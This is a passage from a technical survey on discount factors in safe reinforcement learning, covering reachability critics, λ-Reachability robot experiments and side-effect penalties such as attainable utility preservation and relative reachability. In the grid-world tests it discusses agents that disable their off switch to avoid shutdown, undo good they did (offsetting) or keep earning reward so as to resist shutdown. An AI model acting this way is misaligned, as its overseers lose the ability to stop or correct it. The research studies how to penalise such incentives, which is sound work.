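| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 239 |
| 0.999 | 96 | 693 | 2,397 |

In the top left cell, the critic classifies the state one step before an inevitable failure as safe. A designer can get earlier warnings by scoring a collision as −10 instead of −0.1, but then the size of the value no longer measures a physical distance. A margin that shrinks as the failure approaches, like the distance to a wall, also gives an earlier warning than one that stays at +1 and then drops.

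Training usually raises $\gamma$ gradually because a low $\gamma$ converges quickly to a short-sighted answer, which later stages correct at a higher $\gamma$. But if the final $\gamma$ is below 1, some states from which failure is unavoidable still look safe. Rao and colleagues therefore use the sign of the value to identify the safe set only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Approximation errors make it hard to use a $\gamma$ close to 1 with a neural network. If every update adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the errors can build up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An error of 0.01 per update can become 0.1 at a discount of 0.9 and 1 at a discount of 0.99, which in the worst case is enough to move a true value of −1 or +1 to zero. Raising $\gamma$ therefore reduces the bias from discounting but lets approximation errors accumulate more. The contraction proof also assumes exact updates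 at every state, which a network trained on samples doesn't make.

Fisac and colleagues checked their learned results against analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. This is good evidence that the method can work on systems far too large for grid-based methods, though no exact solution is available to check the results for the larger systems.

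### A discount that keeps the sign

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the 2019 equation for inserting its discount ad hoc. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, likewise object that earlier discounted forms obtained a contraction by changing what the value means. They discount each margin before taking the minimum. In discrete steps, and for avoiding failure, that gives

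$$V(x_0) = \min_{k\ge 0}\, \gamma^k g(x_k), \qquad V(x) = \min\{g(x),\, \gamma V(x')\}$$

The update is again a contraction. Multiplying a negative margin by $\gamma^k$ leaves it negative, so any future failure makes the value negative at every discount. In the example, the value $n$ steps before failure is $-\gamma^n$, so the doomed state is never classified as safe.

The further away a failure is, the closer the value is to zero. At a discount of 0.9, the value 50 steps before the failure is −0.005. For an agent that stays safe forever, the discounted margins shrink towards zero, so the value is zero however wide the real margins are. A learned critic would therefore have to distinguish −0.005 from 0. A discounted risk has the same problem, because in this example the value is the discounted risk with a minus sign. El-Hajj and colleagues prove their results for systems with known, deterministic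 dynamics that don't change over time, and their experiments confirm that the boundary between positive and negative values matches the one from standard solvers. However, the theorem guarantees that the sign is preserved only for the exact value, not for a network's estimate.

### What randomness does to a minimum

So far, each state has had only one possible future. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual worst-case value applies only to deterministic systems and policies. Averaging over next states, as Rao and colleagues' equation does after the adversary moves, changes what the value's sign means. For example, if the next state has a value of +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, the average is +0.2, which is positive even though the agent fails four times in ten.

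Ganai and colleagues also find that the worst-case value is a weak training signal. A robot that will certainly hit a wall later, with a margin of −1, gets no credit for avoiding scrapes of −0.5 on the way, however many there are, because the minimum stays at −1. The 2019 discount gives it a little credit, since the current margin always has weight $1-\gamma$, but this credit vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

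Their own method learns the probability of a violation and uses a discounted sum of costs to improve safety. The probability estimate needs a discount to converge, which turns it into a discounted risk. When they switched from the cost sum back to the worst-case value, the agent accumulated much more cost. They attribute this to the weak signal and to the lack of a guarantee that minimising the worst violation will return the agent to safety when it can get there.

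### λ-Reachability: stability and horizon as separate settings

In the 2019 equation, one number has two jobs. Stable learning needs $\gamma$ below 1, and an accurate value needs it near 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, give each job its own parameter. (Their $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier.) They measure danger instead of margin, so their equations have a maximum where the ones above have a minimum. In terms of margins, each training update works like this:

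1. Draw a random look-ahead length $n$. The chance of going on for another step is always $\lambda$, so the average length is $1/(1-\lambda)$.
2. Take the smallest margin the agent actually recorded over those $n$ steps.
3. With probability $\delta^n$, also take the critic's own estimate at the state where the look-ahead stops, and use it if it is smaller. Otherwise ignore it.
4. Move the critic's estimate for the starting state towards the result.

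The critic's own guesses enter only in step 3, and less often the longer the look-ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected update is a contraction for any $\delta$ below 1, with the factor

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}[\delta^n] = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}$$

They also prove that the solution approaches the true worst-case value as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Their main experiments set both parameters to 0.99. The average look-ahead is then 100 steps and $\rho$ is about 0.5, so each exact update roughly halves the largest error. The 2019 equation with an effective horizon of 100 steps removes 1% per update. An error of 0.01 per update can therefore build up to about 0.02 with their method, compared with 1 under the 2019 equation.

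Some optimism remains at any $\lambda$ below 1. For the margin that falls from +1 to −1, the exact equation with both parameters at 0.99 gives a value that still looks safe when the failure is 167 or more steps away. This is a considerable improvement on the 2019 equation, whose value at the same setting looks safe when the failure is only 69 steps away.

The experiments simulate a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 37 joints. The first task is walking on flat ground, where the robot is unsafe if its body drops below 0.2 metres or tilts more than 45 degrees. The second adds slopes and stairs, with a scan of the terrain as extra input. In the third, a light ball flies at the robot every three to five seconds, and being hit is also unsafe. Chen and colleagues first trained a policy for each task and then held it fixed. They recorded runs that began with a random disturbance and trained critics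 to predict the policy's worst future danger.

The main comparison method, discounted policy evaluation, uses the 2019 equation with $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. A supervised critic learns directly from the worst danger in each complete recording. This critic serves as a reference because complete recordings are often unavailable in practice.

Temporal recall measures how early the first warning comes, as a share of the time from the start of a run to the failure. Value error is the mean squared difference from the worst danger later recorded. Each cell gives recall, then value error:

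| Critic | Flat ground | Rough ground | Flying ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ-Reachability, λ = 0.99 | 99.98%, 0.09 | 97.92%, 0.08 | 99.40%, 0.13 |
| λ = 0.95 | 99.97%, 0.11 | 96.43%, 0.09 | 98.63%, 0.12 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.52%, 0.71 | 52.40%, 0.27 | 44.80%, 0.16 |
| λ = 0 | 26.39%, 1.00 | 21.97%, 0.39 | 23.85%, 0.18 |
| Discounted policy evaluation | 22.05%, 1.04 | 21.94%, 0.40 | 22.61%, 0.18 |
| Supervised reference | 99.99%, 0.05 | 99.35%, 0.09 | 99.72%, 0.14 |

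The 2019 discount probably didn't cause this very large gap, because the critic with $\lambda = 0$, which has no $\gamma$, did almost as badly. Both critics use a one-step update, which passes information about a failure back only one step at a time. Training in simulation lasted only 2,000 steps, and the targets came from a copy of the network that moved 5% towards the current one every ten steps. By a rough calculation, information about a failure could travel back only about ten steps in that time, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

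Value error is a poor guide to safety. In the flying-ball task, the critic with $\lambda = 0.99$ and discounted policy evaluation had similar errors, 0.13 and 0.18, but the first classed 6% of doomed states as safe and the second classed 60%. Recall is also insufficient on its own, so both measures are needed to rule out a critic that scores 100% on recall by classing every state as unsafe.

Lowering $\delta$ made the critics use their own estimates less often, which made their predictions worse. On flat ground, recall fell from 99.99% at $\delta = 0.99$ to 94.56% at 0.9 and 82.47% at 0.5, while value error rose from 0.09 to 0.43 and 0.62. With the flying ball, recall fell from 99.36% to 93.93% and 91.70%. Value error hardly changed, but the share of doomed states classed as safe rose from 6% to 18% and 22%. So $\delta$ affects accuracy as well as stability, at least while $\lambda$ is below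 1. Capping the look-ahead at 50 steps instead of 200 made almost no difference, which suggests that most failures in these runs came soon after the disturbance, so the experiments provide little evidence about dangers hundreds of steps away.

Chen and colleagues also applied critics trained in simulation to recordings of a real G1 with 29 joints, in which people pushed the robot or threw balls at it. With balls, recall was 73.6% for the new critic at $\lambda = 0.99$ and 13.5% for discounted policy evaluation. With pushes, the shorter look-ahead of $\lambda = 0.5$ had the best recall of the new critics, at 84.3%, compared with 80.9% at $\lambda = 0.99$ and 62.1% for discounted policy evaluation. Chen and colleagues suggest that long predictions suffer more from noisy body sensors, while a motion-capture system tracked the ball smoothly. This comparison is less clean than the simulated one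 because, for the real robot, only the new critics were trained with extra loss terms, including one for getting the sign right.

Two implementation choices tend to make the safety values optimistic. The network starts with a strongly safe value everywhere, and when its two critics disagree about a later state, the update uses the safer of their two estimates. Both choices stop false alarms from sustaining themselves, as in the loop that a critic wrongly valued at −3. But they also mean that a dangerous situation missing from the training data may well receive a safe value. The proofs don't cover this problem because they concern exact solutions and endless runs. The labels have a similar weakness, because Chen and colleagues assume that a robot still safe at the end of a recording would have stayed safe.

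### Discounting the way back to safety

The safe-arrival value in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* does without margins, partly because critics trained on them are sensitive to the scale and shape of the margin function. It needs a base set instead, meaning a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe forever. With $\beta$ as the discount factor, the value satisfies

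$$V(x) = b(x) + \beta\, c(x)\, V(x')$$

where $b(x)$ is 1 inside the base set and 0 elsewhere, and $c(x)$ is 1 only while the agent has neither arrived nor failed. In a deterministic system, the solution is $\beta^N$ if the agent safely reaches the base set after $N$ steps, and 0 if it never does.

The sign is therefore exact at any discount. The update is also a contraction with factor $\beta$, so there is no need to push the discount towards 1.

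The discount is useful here because it favors reaching the base set sooner. Without it, arriving in 5 steps and arriving in 500 are both worth 1, and an agent could stay within reach of the base set forever without entering it. With $\beta = 0.9$, arrival in 5 steps is worth 0.59 and arrival in 20 steps is worth 0.12, so the best policy always takes the fastest safe route. Speed matters because the method counts a state as recoverable only if the agent can get back within a fixed time.

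The preference for speed is dangerous when outcomes are random. At this discount, a route that arrives in 5 steps with probability 0.9, and otherwise fails, is worth 0.53, while a route that always arrives in 10 steps is worth 0.35. The agent would therefore accept a 10% chance of failure to save five steps. Even in a deterministic system, the value doesn't depend on how narrowly a route misses an obstacle, so if the model is wrong, the fastest route could end in a collision.

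The sign of a learned value is unreliable, because a neural network can easily output a small positive value for a state from which the agent cannot return to the base set. The paper's safety guarantee therefore doesn't rest on the learned value. Training uses the value to produce a backup policy, and at run time the method simulates that policy from the current state to check that it reaches the base set in time. A final layer then uses the safety margins along the simulated route to adjust the agent's action so that such a return stays possible. If the backup policy is poor, fewer states pass the check and the agent has fewer actions available, but the guarantee still holds.

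The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions: a deterministic and accurate model of the system, a certified base set, a starting state from which the backup policy can return, and a controller that acts fast enough. All 10,000 test episodes were safe in each of two simulated tasks, lane keeping and a quadrotor loop under a ceiling.

The learned backup policy also let the agent return safely from more states than a hand-designed one did. For the quadrotor, the share of relevant states with a safe return rose from 60% to 84%, and from 35.5% to 69.3% near the ceiling. When the experimenters removed the final layer after training, no quadrotor episode stayed safe.

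## Can a second value function measure side effects?

All the safety signals described so far require someone to define harm in advance, as an error state, a cost or a margin. That is hard for side effects, which are damage the designer didn't think to mention. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because neither its task reward nor its safety cost includes vases. Several methods, most of them from 2018 to 2022, try to detect such damage with auxiliary value functions, which estimate how well the agent could pursue various other goals. The methods penalise actions that change those estimates.

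### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Besides its task reward $R$, the agent has auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For each $R_i$, it learns a value $Q_i(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally for $R_i$. The $Q_i$ are general value functions, and the agent never has to follow their target policies.

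The method needs an action $\varnothing$ that does nothing. The penalty for any other action is the total change it makes to the auxiliary values, compared with doing nothing for one step:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent then learns its task from the reward

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{S}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

where the scale $S$ is the sum of all the auxiliary values of doing nothing, $Q_1(s,\varnothing) + \dots + Q_N(s,\varnothing)$.

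Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$ is a number that the designer fixes in advance.

Suppose a robot stands next to a vase, five steps from a window. One auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the robot holds the intact vase, and another pays 1 for every step it stands at the window. The robot can step round the vase or walk through it, and both bring the window one step nearer. At a discount of 0.9, the values are:

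| Action | Value of holding the vase | Value of standing at the window | Penalty | Penalty divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.10 | 5.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Step round the vase | 7.29 | 5.90 | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 5.90 | 8.69 | 0.65 |

Breaking the vase costs about six times as much as stepping round it, although nobody labelled it as harm.

In this example, one auxiliary reward concerns the vase. Turner and colleagues instead drew their auxiliary rewards at random, giving every state a number between 0 and 1. This can still work because breaking the vase permanently rules out every state in which it is intact, and most random rewards give high numbers to some of those states.

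The penalty also applies when an auxiliary value rises, even though a more capable agent could also do more good. This is needed to penalize the agent for disabling its off switch. If people are about to shut the agent down, disabling the switch makes every auxiliary goal easier to achieve than doing nothing would, so a penalty on decreases alone would not apply.

### Tests in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids, with episodes of at most 20 steps. The agent could earn a task reward of 1, and a hidden performance score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect. In the table, "crate" means pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, "person" means bumping into someone, "switch" means disabling an off switch, "rescued vase" means saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to be destroyed, and "pallet" means interfering with a moving pallet.

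| Agent | Crate | Person | Switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model of the future | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
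| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The experiments used 30 auxiliary rewards, but five were enough in the crate grid. Turner and colleagues take this as support for their idea that the best achievable values of different goals are correlated, so protecting random goals tends to protect the one the designer intended.

The version without a model fails the switch test because it compares the action with only one step of inaction. After that step, the do-nothing estimate assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal, which may include disabling the switch at the next opportunity. In the paper's worked example, disabling the switch therefore receives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the paper's discount of 0.996. The full method uses a perfect model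 to simulate the action followed by inaction, up to step nine, and compares that with inaction throughout.

The penalty can also count success as a side effect. In four of the grids, reaching the goal ends the episode, so every auxiliary value drops to zero and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. The agent's reward for finishing is then $1-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

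Passing the switch test is also only modest evidence about more capable agents. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact but says he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

### A larger test: SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved the method to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, but the reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

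Assigning a random number to every state is impractical when there are billions of them. The agent therefore moved at random for its first 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each resulting image into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned the value function for this reward over a million steps, then held it fixed and trained on the task with the AUP penalty while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

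In the easiest building task, the method's side effects were 27.8% of ordinary PPO's. In a harder one with randomly spawning cells, they were 39% of PPO's, and the method earned 111% of PPO's reward. Results were weaker in the other two tasks. The method cut side effects by only about a quarter in the removal task, and in a building task with more green cells, it had 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward.

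A simpler penalty on every change from the starting state caused fewer side effects in the removal task and the building task with more green cells, though it earned less reward. It usually earned no reward in the task with spawning cells, where the world changes no matter what the agent does. This is decent evidence that auxiliary values can separate serious changes from trivial ones better than a count of changed cells.

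But the evidence has limits. Except in one sweep of settings, agents were scored on the same set of eight levels they trained on, and results varied between sets. In that sweep, which reused the easiest building task, the agent with default settings caused just over half the side effects that PPO did. Four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked worse than one, the opposite of the pattern in the small grids. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who don't have an explanation for it.

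### Relative reachability and future tasks

Relative reachability, which AUP generalises, asks which states the agent could still get to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state $s'$ that inaction would have produced:

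$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

A world with two vases has four states, depending on which vases are broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. If the penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the start, it would be 1 in both cases, and an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking the other.

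Krakovna and colleagues found this weakness in the crate grid. An agent with the return-to-start penalty pushed the crate into the corner, since moving it in any direction incurred the maximum penalty. With either relative reachability or the AUP penalty, the agent pushed the crate to a recoverable position. In a later revision, the agent passed the crate, vase and conveyor-belt tests with both measures when it compared each action with one step of inaction. This suggests that relative reachability's failure on the rescued vase in the table above came largely from its baseline, not from measuring states instead of rewards.

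Exact relative reachability takes a lot of computation because it requires a value for every pair of states. A grid with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs, while AUP requires one value function for each auxiliary reward.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding the agent for preserving options instead of penalising it for losing them. The reward is calculated as if a second, unknown task will follow the current one without a reset, and will require the agent to reach a randomly chosen state $g_i$. If that takes $N_i(s)$ steps from the current state $s$, the task is worth $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$. At each step, the agent receives an average of these values over the possible goal states, multiplied by 1 if the current task ends there and by $1-\gamma$ otherwise. This again treats the discount $\gamma$ as the chance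 that an episode continues.

On its own, this reward encourages meddling. If a person is about to eat a dish of sushi, tasks that involve the dish will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start and is now in state $s'$. Each future task is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big]$$

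so the slower of the two determines the value. Saving the sushi earns nothing if the imaginary agent could no longer reach it. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that the auxiliary reward alone never makes interference better than inaction.

The exact method avoided both interference and side effects in all four grids where it could run. Without the imaginary agent, it took the sushi in every episode. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. It caused 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase grid, 0.22 in the crate grid, and 1.04 in the largest puzzle, where an agent without the auxiliary reward caused 3. The exact agent used a discount factor of 0.99 and the approximate agent used 0.95, so the approximation may not explain the whole gap.

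### What the auxiliary discount changes

The AUP experiments used the same discount for the task and the auxiliary values, 0.996 in the small grids and 0.97 in SafeLife. The future-tasks agents also used one discount for both. Turner and colleagues varied the discount in the small grids, but they changed it for both at once. None of these studies set out to test what happens when the two discounts differ, although relative reachability gives the auxiliary discount its own symbol, $\gamma_r$, and Krakovna and colleagues compared values of 0.99 and 1.

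The next table gives the scaled penalties from the vase example, recalculated at several values of the auxiliary discount to show its effect by itself. The last column gives the number of harmless steps whose penalties would add up to the vase penalty if every step had the same penalty as the first.

| Auxiliary discount | Step round the vase | Walk through the vase | Harmless steps that cost as much as the vase |
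|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 51 |
| 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.51 | 126 |

With a short auxiliary horizon, the agent receives a large penalty just for moving, because a goal loses a good part of its value when it is one step further away. At a discount of 0.9, a detour of seven extra steps would incur a larger penalty than breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues also found that low discounts produced a large penalty on movement in their grids. In the crate grid, the best discount was about 0.996. Performance fell at discounts closer to 1 because the auxiliary values took more experience to learn.

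Turner and colleagues give a bound in the SafeLife paper that makes this more general. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, the best achievable value of any reward between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

The largest possible difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$. A change that takes ten steps to undo can therefore produce up to 65% of the maximum at a discount factor of 0.9, 26% at 0.97 and 4% at 0.996. With a long horizon, the penalty falls mostly on irreversible changes, while a short horizon penalises reversible changes almost as heavily.

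A short horizon also hides damage to distant goals. At SafeLife's discount of 0.97, a goal 100 steps away has only 5% of the weight of an immediate one, so ruining it barely changes the auxiliary value. But a longer horizon doesn't fix every omission. In the off-switch example, the one-step penalty stays at 1 at any discount while the scale grows with the horizon, so the relative penalty shrinks.

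The auxiliary discount changed the agent's behaviour in a conveyor-belt test of relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent with one that had never acted, so the vase was broken in the baseline. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and a penalty only on decreases in reachability, taking the vase off the belt incurred no penalty, because the agent could still put it back later and let it break. The agent saved the vase and left it alone. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the broken state was slightly less reachable than in the baseline because it was a few steps further away, and the agent was penalised for this at every step. It ended the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

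There is also a theoretical reason to use two discounts. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that doesn't know its true reward but will learn it with probability $p$ at every step. Until then, an optimal policy maximises the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s,\gamma)]$$

at the shorter discount $(1-p)\gamma$, where the averages run over the rewards that might turn out to be true. The second term is the value of being able to pursue the right reward afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.1$, the agent plans over about 9 steps before the correction, but its auxiliary values look 100 steps ahead. The long horizon makes sense because the consequences of the agent's early actions outlast the period of uncertainty.

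The paper's experiments don't test this split. Turner and colleagues revealed the true reward at step 10 and scored an ordinary AUP agent, with a discount of 0.996, on 1,000 random goals it had not seen. It beat an agent with no penalty on 78% of these goals in the crate grid but only 49% in the person grid. They also say they haven't derived AUP from their theory, so the theorem supports the general idea of preserving options more than the AUP formula.

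### Undoing, meddling and slow harm

The conveyor-belt failure is an example of offsetting, where the agent undoes the good it did by completing its task. Comparing each action with one step of inaction prevents this, because saving the vase then counts as a change only once. Krakovna and colleagues object that it also removes the agent's incentive to undo its own side effects. Suppose an agent opens a front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs a penalty for the future damage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase would break if it did nothing, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty.

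They prefer to compare outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, and to prevent bad offsetting through a task reward given in every state where the task remains done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reply that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also encourage the agent to ignore other damage. Some tasks also have no finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. Lindner et al. consider offsetting unsolved, which seems right, since telling good offsetting from bad requires knowing which effects the task was meant to produce.

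Interference with changes made by others has a clearer remedy, at least in deterministic worlds, where the baseline is exactly what would have happened anyway. This is harder when chance is involved. If a visitor knocks over a vase in 10% of visits, the agent should let that happen but still avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing two futures with identical chance events, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

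Spreading harm over many steps doesn't necessarily avoid the AUP penalty, because the small penalties add up. If an auxiliary value falls by 1 at each of 100 steps, the penalties total the same as for a single fall of 100, before scaling. But the agent discounts later penalties at its task discount, which reduces the total for the gradual fall to about 63 at a discount of 0.99 and about 10 at 0.9. A long auxiliary horizon would therefore not stop a short-sighted agent from doing slow damage. The one-step comparison can also understate each step's effect, as it did with the off switch.

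Simulating inaction further ahead helps with delayed harm but creates other problems. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps is then judged as if it could not control its landing. Inaction may also be a bad standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the agent does nothing. The agent would get no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

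More recent work still compares actions with inaction but changes the values being compared. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the negative changes in several imagined value functions. This avoids penalising improvements but loses the benefit AUP seeks by counting increases. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers and adjust $\lambda$ after each observed outcome. This addresses a practical weakness of the older methods, for which Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering $\lambda$ in fixed steps can take an agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

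## Does a separate discount make learning easier?

A discount affects both what a value measures and how hard that value is to learn. There are good reasons to expect task reward and safety cost to be easiest to learn at different discounts, and some agents have done better with separate discounts. But nearly all the experiments concern task rewards or exploration bonuses rather than safety costs.

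### Bias, variance and delay

A short horizon makes value estimates less noisy, including estimates of discounted risk, but it also biases them by leaving out real consequences.

Suppose two actions differ only in one consequence of size $\Delta$, which arrives $k$ steps later, while every step of an endless run adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the discounted return, the difference between the actions is $\gamma^k\Delta$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. The ratio of the two is

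$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\,\gamma^k\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$$

This ratio is largest at $\gamma = \sqrt{k/(k+1)}$, where the effective horizon is roughly $2k$ steps. The number of runs needed to detect the difference grows with the inverse square of the ratio. For each delay, the table gives this number as a multiple of its value at the best discount.

| Discount factor | Consequence after 5 steps | Consequence after 100 steps |
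|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 27 million |
| 0.99 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.995 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 34 | 2.2 |

If an agent's task rewards arrive within 5 steps and its dangers after 100, a shared discount of 0.99 is a tolerable compromise, though the task then needs nearly four times as much data. A shared discount of 0.9 would suit the task but make the dangers practically undetectable. Separate discounts let each objective use a value that suits it.

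The best discount here depends only on the delay, and rarity affects how much data the critic needs. Suppose a cost of 1 occurs by chance at 0.1% of steps, and one action raises the chance of a cost 100 steps later by one percentage point. Even at the best discount, each action needs about 22,000 runs before the difference reaches two standard errors. For a dense reward with $\Delta = \sigma$ and a delay of 5 steps, about 120 runs are enough.

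A similar trade-off appears when an agent plans with an imperfect model of the world. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, study agents that face outside events they can't control, such as a hospital that allocates beds without knowing how many patients will arrive. They use the Blackwell discount factor $\gamma_B$, above which a longer horizon no longer improves the best policy. If the agent plans at a lower discount $\gamma$, its loss is at most

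$$\frac{\gamma_B-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_B)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e\,D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $e$ is the error in the model of outside events and $D$ is the most that those events can change a state's value. With $\gamma_B = 0.99$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bias term from $90R_{\max}$ to zero, while the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in the variance term rises from 9 to 99. The bound is too loose to pick a discount with, since no value can exceed $100R_{\max}$ anyway. But $\gamma_B$ depends on the reward, so a task and a safety cost in the same world can have different ones. A horizon longer than the signal requires only adds variance.

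More data favours a longer horizon. *POMRL* (2022) restates a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and colleagues, in which the variance term shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that intermediate discounts worked best, and that the best discount rose as the model learned from more runs. A safety objective needs a long horizon to give early warning, but a careful agent seldom visits the states near a failure, so it has little data there, which favours a short horizon.

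### Two discounts in an exploration agent

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave an Atari agent two rewards, each with its own discount. One was the game's score, and the other was a bonus for novelty. A network learned to predict the output of a fixed random network, and the agent earned a larger bonus where the prediction was poor, which usually meant the scene was unfamiliar. The value network had one output head for each reward, and the agent added the two values.

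The main tests used Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. With both discounts at 0.99 and both returns stopping at "game over", a single head did slightly better than two. Raising the score's discount to 0.999 while keeping the bonus's at 0.99 greatly improved performance, but then raising the bonus's discount to 0.999 as well made performance worse.

This is direct evidence for separate discounts, but it's shaky. The results are averages over five random seeds, and when Burda and colleagues reran the best setting with ten new seeds and newer code, performance was very different. They suspect that early choices, such as which way to leave the first room, strongly affect the outcome.

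The experiment also doesn't imply that a safety cost should have the shorter discount. The novelty bonus fades as the agent gets used to the game, so a long-horizon critic may predict bonuses that will be gone by the time the agent arrives. A staircase stays just as dangerous however familiar it becomes, so this reason for a shorter discount doesn't apply to its safety cost.

Burda and colleagues also expected separate value functions to help because the score's rules are fixed while the bonus keeps changing. Their single-head comparison didn't show this benefit, but a similar argument applies to safety. A critic trained on the blended signal $r-\lambda c$ has a new target whenever the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ changes. Separate critics for $r$ and $c$ avoid this problem, though their targets still change as the policy improves.

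### A discount for each part of the reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Discounting Reinforcement Learning Based on Reward Decomposition*, extend the idea to any number of rewards. Most reward functions are sums of several components. A walking robot, for example, might earn reward for progress and lose it for wasted energy or a fall. They object to giving every component the same discount regardless of what it represents, so their model gives each component its own. They provide a version of Q-learning for small problems, a version of DQN for discrete actions, and an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy, for continuous actions.

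They report more flexible and precise models of complex tasks, and behaviour closer to the intended objectives. These benefits come mainly from stating the objective more accurately, which can bring an agent's behaviour closer to what its designer wants even if learning is no easier. To isolate the effect on learning, an experiment has to hold the objective fixed and change only the discount used in training.

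### When the true objective has no discount

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) scored PPO agents on the undiscounted sum of rewards in six simulated robot tasks, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps and 30 runs per setting. They tried critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. Although a discount of 1 matches the score exactly, it usually hurt performance, and the best discount was always below 1.

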